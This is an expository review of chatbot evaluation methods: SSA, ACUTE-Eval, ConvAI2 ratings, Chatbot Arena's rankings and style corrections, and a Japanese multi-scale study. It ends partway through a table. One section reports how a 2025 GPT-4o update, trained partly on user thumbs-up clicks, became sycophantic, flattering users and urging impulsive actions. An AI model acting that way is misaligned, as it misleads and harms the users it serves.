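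Other researchers have responded by measuring more qualities. *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (2024) uses eight yes-or-no questions. Two cover sensibleness and specificity, and the others include whether the user felt an emotional connection to the reply and whether they would want to talk to the chatbot again. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) drops both SSA questions and uses a language model to score chatbots on tone, empathy, ethical guidance and engagement.

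SSA is hard to use across research groups, even just to rank chatbots. Roller and colleagues complained that Google had released neither the 1,477 snippets nor the exact wording of the questions. They also noticed that people in the published chats knew which chatbot they were talking to, because they typed things like "Hi Meena!" *Building a Role Specified Open-Domain Dialogue System Leveraging Large-Scale Language Models* (2022) used SSA on a chatbot with a fixed role and warned that exact comparison with Google's scores was difficult. The researchers had to measure human performance afresh, from 100 phone calls.

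### What LaMDA added

Google moved beyond two questions within two years. Thoppilan and colleagues found that sensibleness and specificity were no longer enough as models improved. If a user asks how to throw a ball, a chatbot could answer that you pick it up and then throw it. This is sensible and specific, but a reply that describes how to hold the ball, swing your arm and release it is much better.

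They therefore added interestingness. Raters mark a reply as interesting if it would probably hold people's attention or make them curious, or if it is witty, insightful or surprising. They also extended the chain of rules, so that a reply that isn't specific can't be interesting. Five crowd workers again rated each reply to the same 1,477 snippets, and a reply counted as sensible, specific or interesting if at least three of them said yes.

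The team also measured safety as the share of replies that broke none of a list of rules against harmful, biased or misleading content, and groundedness as the share of replies with claims about the outside world that a known source could support. For chatbots with a particular job, such as teaching children about animals, raters judged whether replies were helpful and fitted the role.

Keeping these scores separate showed that making the model larger without further training improved quality but did little for safety, which a combined score would have obscured. The team also read the replies with low safety or groundedness scores to work out what to fix. In the end, 73.2% of LaMDA's claims about the outside world had support from a known source.

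The extra scores also help when an old one is close to its maximum. LaMDA's replies made sense 92.3% of the time, and human replies scored 94% on the same snippets in the Meena study. At that level, sensibleness can hardly separate two good chatbots. However, the scores added for LaMDA mostly concern the content of a reply. The raters were outsiders who judged one reply after at most three turns of conversation, and they were not asked whether the chatbot seemed warm, attentive or trustworthy. Thoppilan and colleagues mention that LaMDA could exploit users' trust, but only as a subject for future research.

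### How ACUTE-Eval works

*ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) has people compare whole conversations instead of scoring them. Comparisons of single replies don't let judges see the whole conversation. Scores are a problem because people use scales unevenly, and because the first chatbot they meet affects how they rate the next.

To compare chatbots A and B, the researchers take these steps:

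1. They collect conversations between people and each chatbot, usually about 100 per chatbot.
2. They show a judge one conversation with A and one with B, side by side. The chatbots' turns are in colour and the human turns are in grey, so that the judge concentrates on the chatbots.
3. They ask one question, such as "Which speaker sounds more human?" The judge must choose one of the two and should give a short reason.
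4. They repeat this with other judges and other pairs of conversations, count the votes and run a binomial test.

The binomial test gives the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the chatbots were equally good and each vote were a coin toss. With 100 votes, a 61 to 39 split is significant at the usual 5% level, and a 60 to 40 split falls just short.

Crowd workers can be careless, so the method has several checks. The first pair each worker sees contains a conversation between two people and one between a person and a weak chatbot. Li and colleagues throw out the votes of anyone who fails to prefer the conversation between the two people, and of anyone who never gives a reason. They also let each worker judge only a few pairs, because results in early trials were harder to repeat when one person cast many votes. They also compared a chatbot with itself on three of the questions,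 and each vote came out close to 50–50, as it should.

ACUTE-Eval lets researchers reuse old conversations. Roller and colleagues compared BlenderBot with Meena, which Google had not released, by showing judges the Meena conversations that Google had published. But as *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* (2020) points out, researchers have to pay for both the conversations and the votes, which can cost more than ordinary ratings when there are many systems to compare (seven chatbots and a human, for example, make 28 pairs).

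### Choosing the wording

Because the wording of a survey question affects the answers, Li and colleagues tested different wordings before using ACUTE-Eval. They wrote 13 questions about how engaging, interesting, human and knowledgeable a speaker was. For each of their two types of conversation, they picked one pair of transcripts in which the human speaker was clearly better than a weak, repetitive chatbot. About 20 judges answered each question, and the researchers kept the wordings on which most judges agreed.

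For interestingness, agreement ranged from 69.6% to 86.7%, depending on the question's wording. The best wording told judges to suppose that one speaker was interesting and the other boring, and then asked which was interesting. "Which speaker is more interesting to talk to?" reached 81.5%, "Who would you rather talk to for fun?" reached 70.8%, and asking which speaker was more boring had the lowest agreement. For engagingness, the best wording was "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?", at 87.5%. Roller and colleagues later used it for BlenderBot.

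The study is a sensible precaution, but the differences are less certain than they appear. With 20 judges, 86.7% against 69.6% is about 17 votes against 14, and chance could easily produce that gap. The percentages also cannot fall below 50%, because with only two answers at least half of the judges must agree.

High agreement does not show that a question is valid because, as Li and colleagues point out, judges can agree without understanding the question as the researcher intended. The chatbot in the test pair repeated itself, which people dislike, so a wording could get high agreement just by making judges notice the repetition. Asking who you would prefer to talk to for a long time may measure engagement, but it is also a question about general preference, and a judge could equally choose the speaker who seemed kinder or made fewer mistakes.

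### More sensitive than ratings, with exceptions

Li and colleagues tested the method on two sets of conversations. In PersonaChat, two strangers get to know each other, each playing a person described in a few sentences such as "I'm left handed". In Wizard of Wikipedia, a speaker who can look things up in Wikipedia discusses a topic with a curious partner. The researchers compared the votes with the Likert ratings that earlier studies had reported for the same systems, and counted how many pairs of systems differed significantly under each method.

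| Conversations and question | Likert ratings | ACUTE-Eval, chats with people |
|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia, engaging | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| PersonaChat, interesting | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| PersonaChat, human | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| PersonaChat, engaging | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

ACUTE-Eval found more differences between chatbots than ratings did in three of the four comparisons, though two of these covered only three pairings because earlier studies had not reported ratings for the rest. ACUTE-Eval did worse than the ratings on the engagingness question for PersonaChat. When Smith and colleagues later compared five methods, ACUTE-Eval was the most sensitive for some pairs of chatbots but not for others.

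The votes did produce a clear ranking on PersonaChat. Humans came first for engagingness, followed by the Polyencoder, which picks its replies from a stock of human-written sentences. The Polyencoder beat every chatbot that composed its own replies. This surprised the researchers because almost all 23 entrants in a recent competition on this task had built chatbots that compose their replies.

On Wizard of Wikipedia, the two methods did not find the same differences. ACUTE-Eval failed to separate the two pairings with nearly even votes. One was between two chatbots that pick stored sentences, one with access to Wikipedia and one without. The other was between a human and the chatbot without access, and the judges preferred the chatbot in 52% of the votes.

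In the Likert ratings, which people gave after a conversation of their own, this human scored 1.2 points higher than this chatbot, twice the largest gap between any two chatbots. So ACUTE-Eval was better at separating chatbots from each other, but it missed one of the largest differences in the ratings.

Li and colleagues don't explain the mismatch. A chatbot that borrows human sentences may read well but be frustrating to talk to, because its replies don't quite answer what the user said. Smith and colleagues similarly suggest that nonsense may be more obvious to someone in the middle of a conversation than to a reader. The raters also saw one conversation at a time while the judges saw two, so the difference between chatting and reading may not fully explain the mismatch.

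### What a vote gives up

A vote measures how many judges preferred a chatbot but not how strongly. A tiny improvement that every judge notices wins 100 to 0, while two very different chatbots that appeal to different people may split the vote 50 to 50. Percentages from different pairings also can't be used as distances between chatbots. In PersonaChat, people beat a chatbot called Lost in Conversation by 65 to 35 on engagingness, but beat another, tuned to be interesting, by only 52 to 48. Yet Lost in Conversation won the direct comparison.

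Doğruöz and Skantze recovered some of this information by replacing the choice with a seven-step scale from "Definitely A" to "Definitely B". On a range from −3 (definitely BlenderBot) to 3 (definitely the human), their judges' average preference was 3.0 for breaking bad news, 1.8 for small talk and 0.0 for persuasion. A majority vote would have given the human a win for both bad news and small talk. With five judges per pair, the exact numbers mean little, but the scale distinguishes a narrow win from a large one.

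A vote also doesn't show why a chatbot won. One version of BlenderBot tied with Meena at 50–50 on engagingness. When Roller and colleagues forced the same model to write at least 20 word pieces per reply, it won 75 to 25. Its average reply grew from 9.5 word pieces to 21.3, while Meena's average was 10.4. The judges may have found the longer replies more informative or more attentive, or may simply have been impressed by the length. Judges' written reasons help a little, but they are optional comments, not measurements.

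Some faults don't show up in any single pair of conversations. BlenderBot used the phrase "Do you have" 110 times in its 100 test conversations, while people used it 6 times in the same number of turns. A judge reading one conversation sees a friendly question about hobbies, but a daily user would soon notice the repetition. Roller and colleagues gave this as one reason not to trust their chatbot's near-tie with human speakers.

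Each vote answers one question, so a researcher who wants to measure several qualities has to repeat the whole comparison for each one. Eight speakers form 28 pairs, so ranking them on ten qualities at 100 votes per pair would take 28,000 votes. In PersonaChat, Li and colleagues asked about engagingness for all 28 pairs but about interestingness and humanness for only ten.

The answers do change with the question. The table shows how often judges chose four versions of BlenderBot over Meena.

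| Version of BlenderBot | Preferred for a long conversation | Sounds more human |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion parameters | 75% | 65% |
| 9.4 billion parameters | 67% | 66% |
| 2.7 billion, trained to avoid overused phrases | 64% | 70% |
| 2.7 billion, no minimum reply length | 50% | 46% |

The version that did best on engagingness came third on humanness, while the one trained to avoid overused phrases came third on engagingness and first on humanness. Some of the gaps are small enough to be chance, but the ranking also changed with the question in PersonaChat, where the chatbot tuned to be interesting narrowly lost to Lost in Conversation on engagingness and beat it on interestingness by 57 to 43. Which chatbot is better therefore depends on the question, and a researcher who asks only one won't find out whether another would have reversed the order.

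### Self-chat

Collecting conversations with people is slow, so Li and colleagues also tried self-chat, in which one model plays both speakers. Judges then compare two self-chats in the usual way. On the engagingness question for PersonaChat, differences were significant in all nine pairings that had Likert ratings, compared with three for chats with people. Self-chat ranked the systems in the same order as chats with people, except for one chatbot.

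The exception was a model from the AI company Hugging Face, which had won the automatic-score part of the competition on this task. It came fourth of the seven chatbots on engagingness in conversations with people, but last in self-chat, where every other system beat it with between 58% and 82% of the votes. When talking to itself, the model quickly began producing degenerate, unnatural text, which a human partner would normally have interrupted by changing the subject.

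Self-chat revealed a real weakness in the model, but one that users would seldom meet. The Hugging Face results were among the most clear-cut in the study, yet they gave the wrong impression of what people would think of the chatbot, so a more sensitive test isn't always a better one. Li and colleagues recommend self-chat for early experiments only. Roller and colleagues used it this way to choose between settings for BlenderBot, with about 140 votes per comparison, and went back to conversations with people for the final tests.

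Self-chat also removes the user from the evaluation. In ordinary ACUTE-Eval, a judge can see how a person responded to the chatbot, including whether they wrote more or gave up. In a self-chat, the chatbot talks only to itself, so a judge can't tell whether it would have paid attention to a user.

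## What a single overall rating or vote leaves out

An ACUTE-Eval judge reads two conversations and casts one vote. Many evaluations collect even less information. The person who held the conversation rates it with a single number, and the chatbot with the higher average rating is considered better. ConvAI2, the 2018 contest whose chat logs Li and colleagues reused to test ACUTE-Eval, picked its winner this way.

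### The ConvAI2 contest

In the final round of the ConvAI2 competition, a crowd worker and a chatbot chatted for four to six turns each, both playing an invented personality. The worker then answered "How much did you enjoy talking to this user?" on a scale from 1 to 4. Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*, report about 100 ratings per chatbot. Lost in Conversation won with an average of 3.11, Hugging Face's model came second with 2.68, and human partners scored 3.48.

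The organisers couldn't explain why the winner beat Hugging Face's model, which had been the best entrant on every automatic score. They compared the two chatbots' reply lengths, use of rare words and repetition, but none of these explained the result. Hugging Face's model repeated itself less, and 97% of its replies were unique, compared with 86% for the winner.

Two annotators read a random sample of the conversations without knowing which chatbot was which. Both preferred Lost in Conversation, as the crowd workers had, and a common complaint was that the other chatbot, Hugging Face's model, asked too many questions. It began a reply with a question word 107 times in its 100 conversations, while people did so 12 times. The organisers found this explanation only by reading the conversations, and they called it tentative.

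The contest also let volunteers chat with the entrants on Facebook Messenger and Telegram. One volunteer typed almost nothing but "Bye" and gave the chatbot 5 out of 5. Another had a sensible conversation about dogs and gave a 4. The organisers had no systematic way to tell the two kinds of rating apart, so they threw out all the volunteers' scores.

### Eight questions about the same conversation

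*What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) kept the contest's enjoyment question and added seven more. The researchers tested 28 versions of one small neural network, trained on Twitter exchanges and then on PersonaChat. The versions differed in how much they repeated themselves, how rare their words were, how closely their replies related to the user's last message, and how often they asked questions. More than 100 crowd workers chatted with each version for six turns and then answered all eight questions. The researchers adjusted the scores for how strict or lenient each worker was.

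The table shows the adjusted averages for human partners and four versions. Both of the last two versions also have the control on repetition.

| Question to the worker | People | Basic version | Less repetition | More questions | Rarer words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much did you enjoy the chat? | 3.04 | 2.29 | 2.82 | 2.99 | 2.96 |
| Was it a bot or a human? | 3.35 | 1.71 | 2.40 | 2.35 | 2.44 |
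| How interesting was it? | 2.92 | 2.29 | 2.84 | 2.92 | 2.94 |
| Did the user pay attention to you? | 3.32 | 2.47 | 3.10 | 3.11 | 3.20 |
| Did the user make sense? | 3.68 | 3.35 | 3.58 | 3.47 | 3.54 |
| How natural was the English? | 3.36 | 3.09 | 3.53 | 3.54 | 3.45 |
| Did the user try to get to know you? (3 is ideal) | 2.44 | 2.42 | 2.62 | 2.66 | 2.56 |
| Did the user avoid repetition? (1 to 3) | 2.79 | 2.08 | 2.86 | 2.81 | 2.84 |

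Repetition was the biggest problem. In the basic version, 47% of two-word sequences had occurred in the chatbot's earlier replies, compared with 5% in conversations written by people. Fixing the repetition raised every score in the table.

The chatbot version that asked more questions nearly matched people on enjoyment (2.99 against 3.04). On whether the partner seemed human, it scored 2.35 against 3.35, where 2 means "probably a bot" and 3 means "probably a human". A study with only one of these ratings would have found either near-parity with people or a large gap, depending on which rating it used. See and colleagues conclude that a chatbot can be enjoyable without seeming human. Without the adjustment for strict and lenient workers, the enjoyment gap is larger (3.07 against 3.31), but the humanness gap is still about one point.

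The best amount of question-asking also depended on the score. Enjoyment was highest when 65.7% of replies contained a question, while the score for paying attention was highest at 48.9%. In the conversations between people in PersonaChat's validation set, only 28.8% of turns contained a question. The pattern is plausible, because a chatbot that keeps asking new questions has less room to respond to the answers, but the evidence for it is weak. Attention scored 3.24 at the 48.9% rate and 3.11 at the 65.7% rate, and each average is uncertain by about 0.1.

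These results don't fit well with the explanation for Hugging Face's defeat. Even when 99.5% of a chatbot's replies contained a question, only 11.9% of workers said that it asked about them too much. The two studies counted questions differently, so the rates aren't comparable, but the number of questions may not have been the whole problem. Dinan and colleagues also noticed entrants asking for things the user had already told them. One asked what the user did for a living after the user had said they worked on computers, and the user replied, "I just told you silly". An enjoyment rating can't show whether users were annoyed by how many questions a chatbot asked or by what it asked.

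Rarer words made the chatbot more specific. When a user said that they were studying law, the basic version answered that it sounded like a lot of fun. With a mild preference for rare words, the chatbot also asked how long the user had been studying. With a stronger preference, it claimed to have majored in its "spiritual full time philosophy test". A moderate setting slightly raised workers' ratings for interest and attention and slightly lowered their ratings for fluency and sense. At the most extreme setting, the rating for sense fell to 2.87, and the rating for interest also fell.

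Using rarer words raised the interest rating only slightly, from 2.84 to 2.94, so See and colleagues showed new workers two conversations side by side and asked which speaker was more interesting. The version with rarer words won 75.5% of the votes against the version that only controlled repetition. A version with still rarer words won 84.1%, although its interest rating had been just 2.93. The researchers suspect that workers in the first test had rated how interesting the task was, since the question was about the conversation and not the speaker. They also think that people use a scale for interest less consistently than one for repetition.

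Adding scales does not guarantee that each one measures what its name suggests. See and colleagues read 100 examples and judged one version of the chatbot less likely to ignore the user, but crowd workers rated it a slightly worse listener. This version used rarer words and made less sense, and the researchers think this bothered workers more than a bland reply that had little to do with what they had said.

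### One pair of chatbots, five methods

See's two tests of interest gave very different impressions of the same chatbots. Smith and colleagues studied this problem directly by applying five methods to four similar chatbots. Their reference point was the version of BlenderBot with 2.7 billion parameters, which they compared with three others:

- the same model without its minimum reply length, which gives shorter replies (the length comparison);
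- a model with 90 million parameters and the same training (the size comparison);
- a model of the same size that had learned only from Reddit, without BlenderBot's further training on conversations (the fine-tuning comparison).

Crowd workers chatted for six turns, and the researchers asked about humanness, interestingness and preference, meaning which chatbot or reply people would prefer in a long conversation. The table shows how often the reference model won on preference. For the two methods that rate one chatbot at a time, the researchers repeatedly sampled ratings and counted how often the reference model scored higher.

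| Method | Length | Size | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two replies at every turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Choose between two whole conversations (ACUTE-Eval) | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Choose between two self-chats | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Label each reply of one chatbot | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Rate one chatbot from 1 to 5 at the end | 58% | 60% | 71% |

People chose the fine-tuned chatbot 93% of the time when they picked reply by reply, but 70% of the time when they compared whole conversations. On humanness the figures were 93% and 54%, so whole-conversation comparisons showed almost no difference. The side-by-side methods also showed a clear advantage for longer replies. This advantage mostly didn't show up in the ratings, because someone who talks to only one chatbot can't compare its short replies with longer ones.

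Part of the gap between 93% and 70% comes from how the researchers counted. In the turn-by-turn method, they ignored the first turn and gave each conversation to the chatbot that won more of the remaining turns. Under this rule, a chatbot that wins three turns out of five in every conversation wins 60% of the turns but 100% of the conversations. When the researchers counted individual turns after the first, the reference model won 82%, so the counting rule accounts for 11 of the 23 points. They chose the rule because it separated the chatbots best. The 93% also comes from only a few dozen conversations.

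None of the five figures is the true size of the difference. Smith and colleagues assumed that the reference model was better and treated a higher win rate as a sign of a more sensitive method. This is reasonable for choosing a method, but it means readers can't compare "preferred 70% of the time" in one paper with "preferred 93% of the time" in another, even if the question is the same.

Ratings on a scale also depended heavily on the day the researchers collected them, probably because different workers were available, so the team had to test all four chatbots at the same time. If one chatbot scored 4.19 one week and another scored 4.02 in a different week, the team would not know which was better.

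Smith and colleagues suggest that seeing the questions about preference, humanness and interestingness together may have helped workers tell these qualities apart, but they didn't test this. When workers chose between replies, they answered only one of the three questions in each conversation, and the win rates were mostly similar whichever question it was. In the single-chatbot test, workers saw all three questions side by side and gave 70% of the reference model's replies a positive label on preference and on humanness, but only 44% on interestingness.

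### Later turns weigh more in the final score

A rating at the end of a conversation has to combine everything that happened in it, and people may not give each moment equal weight. Smith and colleagues could check this because their workers had labelled every reply and then rated the whole conversation. They averaged the three questions and fitted a regression:

final rating = b₀ + b₁ × (label for turn 1) + … + b₆ × (label for turn 6)

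Each of the six coefficients b measures how much the final rating rises with a better label on one turn, with the other turns held constant. The coefficients were generally larger for later turns, which suggests a recency effect, in which people judge a conversation mostly by the part they remember best, the end. Psychologists have found that this effect is stronger when people give their judgment immediately, as these workers did.

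The evidence is only suggestive. It comes from about 270 short conversations, and the first turns are mostly greetings, which may deserve less weight. Workers also gave the last label just before the final rating, so the label could have influenced the rating. But if the effect is real, a chatbot that ignores a user's bad news early on and finishes with a good joke could score higher than one that does the reverse.

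It is also hard to work backwards from the final score to the turns that earned it. *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* describes an attempt to do this with recorded video conversations averaging 31 minutes. Afterwards, each participant rated how positive or negative they had felt overall. The researchers trained a model to score each turn so that the scores would add up to this rating. The best version's mean squared error was 172, only about 30% lower than the 245 from always guessing the average, so most of the variation in how people felt was still unexplained.

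### How public arenas turn votes into a ranking

Since 2023, the best-known single measure of chatbots has been Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, where anyone can vote. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models, and picks the better one or declares a tie. Arena combines the votes into one score per model.

It doesn't simply count wins, because a model that mostly meets weak opponents would look too good. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives every competitor a strength and assumes that the probability of winning depends only on the difference between two strengths. On the scale that Arena borrowed from chess ratings, if two models have scores R_A and R_B:

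P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model with 1,100 points should beat one with 1,000 about 64% of the time. A program finds the set of scores that best fits all the votes. The method can rank two models that users have never compared directly, as long as comparisons with other models link them.

A single rating works only if a chatbot's strength is one quantity. If A beats B and B beats C, the rating model predicts that A beats C, but votes on conversations don't always follow this pattern. In the PersonaChat comparisons, one chatbot did worse than another against people but won when the two were compared directly. A single score also combines everything that influenced the voters, including whether an answer was correct, clear, long or cheerful.

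### Length, formatting and tone

In August 2024, Arena's researchers tried to separate what an answer contained from how it looked. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, gave features of style their own coefficients in the Bradley–Terry calculation, as if length were another competitor. The features were length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases. They measured the difference in length as a share of the two answers' total length:

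(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing the difference in length by the combined length gives 0.02 for responses of 520 and 500 words and 0.33 for responses of 40 and 20 words, which is closer to how a reader would see them. Length was the dominant feature, and formatting mattered much less. Once the calculation adjusted for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

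In 2025 Arena added emojis and tone to the factors it adjusts for, using a language model to sort answers into five tones from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. Adjusting for tone lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and raised that of Claude 3.7.

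These corrections estimate the effect of style from existing votes, so they can be wrong when style and quality are correlated. The researchers give the example of an answer that explains its reasoning step by step, which is both longer and better. Deciding what counts as "style" is also a choice. A cheerful tone may do nothing for a user who wants help with tax rules, but it may be a large part of what makes a conversation good for someone who wants company. Removing its effect from the score makes the ranking more useful to the first user and less useful to the second. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), which describes a rival ranking, also corrects for loading time, a safer choice because waiting has nothing to do with what the chatbot wrote.

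An alternative is to ask about each quality separately. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that people and language-model judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Scoring each answer separately on several dimensions significantly improved the language models' judgments, especially on factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve the crowd workers' judgments. A separate question about accuracy doesn't help much if raters don't check the facts.

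### Choosing which score to publish

Companies also have a reason to optimise for a ranking that matters commercially. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million Arena votes and found that some companies privately tested many unreleased variants and published only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4.

Publishing the best of several scores inflates the result even if the variants are identical, because each score includes some luck. To demonstrate this, researchers entered two copies of one model, Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

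Arena replied, correctly, that the identical copies' scores were within their margins of error, but a company that can choose its best score still gains from chance differences of this size. If the margin of about ±21 points is the usual 95% interval, the standard deviation is about 11. The best of 27 identical copies would then score about 21 points too high on average, enough to make an exactly average model appear to win 53% of its matches.

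Arena estimated that the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrank to nothing as new votes came in. The two figures are compatible, since luck matters less with more votes. The much larger gains in Singh's simulations are less reliable because they depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ, and the paper gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena, and Arena was defending its own product.

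Choosing among variants that really differ is a bigger concern for anyone interested in how a chatbot treats its users. Arena argues that private testing helps companies find their best models, and it does help them find the ones that win the most votes. But a company can also tune a model to win votes. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the publicly released version as a separate entry.

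Arena has since tightened its rules. It said it would mark a score as provisional if a company had tested more than ten variants at once, until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes. Under its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* policy, a company must confirm in writing that the model it tested is the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. The April 2026 version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, limits the ranking to models the public can use, which stops a company from advertising the score of a model nobody can get. It doesn't meet Singh's main demand, which was to publish the score of every variant, including those a company drops.

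### Approval as a training signal: GPT-4o in April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic: it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

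Companies train chatbots partly by scoring the model's replies and adjusting the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. One change in the GPT‑4o update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to these scores as a new reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that clicks in particular can favour agreeable replies. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

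The tests before release missed the same problem as the training. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and in a small user trial, clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns suggested that people liked the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy to check this, and it released the version because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

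A thumbs-up shows that a user liked a reply at that moment. It doesn't distinguish a reply that helped from one that flattered, so a flattering chatbot can gain approval while becoming less trustworthy. The clearest known case of a single approval measure being misleading comes from OpenAI, but the evidence is limited. The account is the company's own, which it called an early assessment, and it published no experiment that separates the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes.

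A longer questionnaire for the same users might not have caught the problem either. Someone who enjoys hearing that their plan is brilliant may well give the chatbot high marks for trust too. The warning came from experienced testers who knew how the model was supposed to behave. OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy, giving more weight to hands-on testing, and letting concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

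### The case for one number

Despite these limitations, the single rating is still used for good reasons, most obviously its low cost. In Smith's study, rating one chatbot on all three questions took about 4.4 hours of paid work, while comparing one pair of chatbots turn by turn took about 5.7 hours for each question. Covering all three questions for two chatbots therefore took roughly 9 hours by rating and 17 by comparison. Outside the laboratory, a rating can be almost free. Amazon's Alexa Prize asked users after each chat, on a scale from 1 to 5, "how do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?" *Sounding Board* (2018) reports that one chatbot had 160,210 conversations of at least three turns in a month. Users rated 43% of them, or about 69,000, but few people would have answered eight questions.

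However, free ratings come only from users who choose to give them. The other 57% of conversations have no score, and the users who didn't rate them may have liked the chatbot less. More extraverted users also tended to give higher ratings, so the average of 3.65 partly reflects the users' personalities.

A single number also ranks chatbots without anyone having to choose weights. ConvAI2's one grand prize, $20,000 in research funding, was awarded based on the enjoyment question. With See's eight scales, somebody would have to decide how much weight to give attention relative to interest, and the choice could change the winner, as it does for Mitsuku and Cleverbot under SSA. An overall rating leaves the weighting to each user. Since users care about different things, this is arguably fairer than using a researcher's formula.

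Asking users may be the best available way to measure whether people like a chatbot in general, since nobody else is better placed to say whether they enjoyed a conversation or would have another. Their ratings may still fail to distinguish similar chatbots. The paper that introduced ABC-Eval, a method of labelling specific behaviours in each reply, found that ratings of a whole conversation's quality had poor sensitivity.

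## Thirteen ratings per conversation: the Japanese chit-chat study

Sugiyama, Mizukami and colleagues (2021), researchers at the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, had people answer 13 questions after every conversation with a chatbot. In *Empirical Analysis of Training Strategies of Transformer-based Japanese Chit-chat Systems*, they criticized earlier work for relying on a few overall measures, such as SSA and ACUTE-Eval, and on a single mixture of training conversations. BlenderBot had beaten Meena after training meant to teach it personality, empathy and knowledge, but nobody had checked whether its users noticed more personality or empathy.

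The researchers also wanted to know whether large neural chatbots worked in Japanese at all. According to NTT's (2020) slides for the Dialogue System Live Competition, a Japanese chatbot contest, hand-written systems had led the first two editions, and Japanese research was far behind English research in public data and model size.

### Three kinds of training conversation

Every chatbot in the study began as a neural network trained on 2.1 billion pairs of messages and replies from Japanese Twitter. The researchers then fine-tuned it, which means that they trained it further on a much smaller set of conversations. They used three sets:

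- **PersonaChat.** This is a Japanese version of the English data set in which strangers play invented characters. Crowd workers wrote 100 characters of five short sentences each, then held 5,000 conversations of 12 to 15 messages in those roles.
- **EmpatheticDialogues.** Each conversation is about a situation that goes with one of 32 emotions. To save money, the researchers had one worker write both sides. There are 20,000 conversations, but each has only four messages.
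- **FavoriteThingsChat.** Eighty people each chatted with more than 60 of the others about things they really liked. This gave 3,480 conversations with an average of about 35 messages. In a published example, a baseball fan and a keen traveller keep asking about each other's hobbies.

BlenderBot's training data also included Wizard of Wikipedia, in which one speaker can look things up. The NTT team tried to build a Japanese version of the dataset but gave up because the speaker with access to Wikipedia saw only the first paragraph of an article, usually a definition, and couldn't build a conversation from it. Translating the English conversations didn't work either, because many of the topics seldom come up in Japanese small talk. FavoriteThingsChat partly filled the gap, since people know a lot about their own hobbies.

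The researchers fine-tuned chatbots on each of the three sets alone, on a mixture of all three the same size as a single set, and on a mixture three times as large. They built each chatbot in four sizes, with 0.35, 0.7, 1.1 and 1.6 billion parameters.

They also built versions that received extra text in addition to the conversation so far. The PersonaChat version got the five sentences about its character, meant to make its replies more consistent. The EmpatheticDialogues version got a description of the situation and the emotion word, meant to make its replies more stable. The FavoriteThingsChat version got only a speaker's ID number. The researchers expected the extra text to help the chatbot write suitable replies, but worried that it would rely too heavily on that text in a long conversation.

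### Eight hundred conversations

The researchers recruited 32 Japanese speakers through the crowdsourcing site Lancers, accepting only workers who did high-quality work. Each worker chatted once with each of 25 chatbots on the messaging app Telegram, for a total of 800 conversations at 300 yen (about three dollars) each. The number 25 is consistent with five training sets in four sizes, plus one version with extra text per set.

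The chatbot opened every conversation with the same greeting. After 15 messages from each side, the worker received a fixed message that time was nearly up. The worker then opened an online form and rated 13 statements from 0 (completely disagree) to 10 (completely agree). The team had adapted the statements from a survey of questionnaires about animated virtual agents, leaving out topics such as the agent's appearance.

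Using the same 32 people for every chatbot was a sensible choice, because a strict rater is then strict with all 25.

The table lists the shortened statements and the average ratings for the three chatbots that learned from a single set and had no extra text.

| Scale | Statement | Empathetic-Dialogues | PersonaChat | FavoriteThings-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | Its messages were humanlike and natural | 5.81 | 5.00 | 6.41 |
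| Ease | It was easy to keep the conversation going | 5.97 | 6.12 | 7.00 |
| Enjoyment | I enjoyed the conversation | 5.16 | 5.50 | 6.97 |
| Empathy | I could empathise with what it said | 4.25 | 4.94 | 6.03 |
| Attentiveness | It was interested in me and keen to talk | 4.31 | 5.34 | 8.12 |
| Trust | What it said was trustworthy | 4.22 | 4.09 | 5.62 |
| Personality | I could sense its personality | 5.53 | 5.19 | 6.09 |
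| Agency | It spoke from its own perspective | 5.78 | 5.00 | 6.22 |
| Topic | It had a topic it wanted to discuss | 5.03 | 5.38 | 7.03 |
| Emotion | It had feelings | 5.53 | 4.66 | 5.69 |
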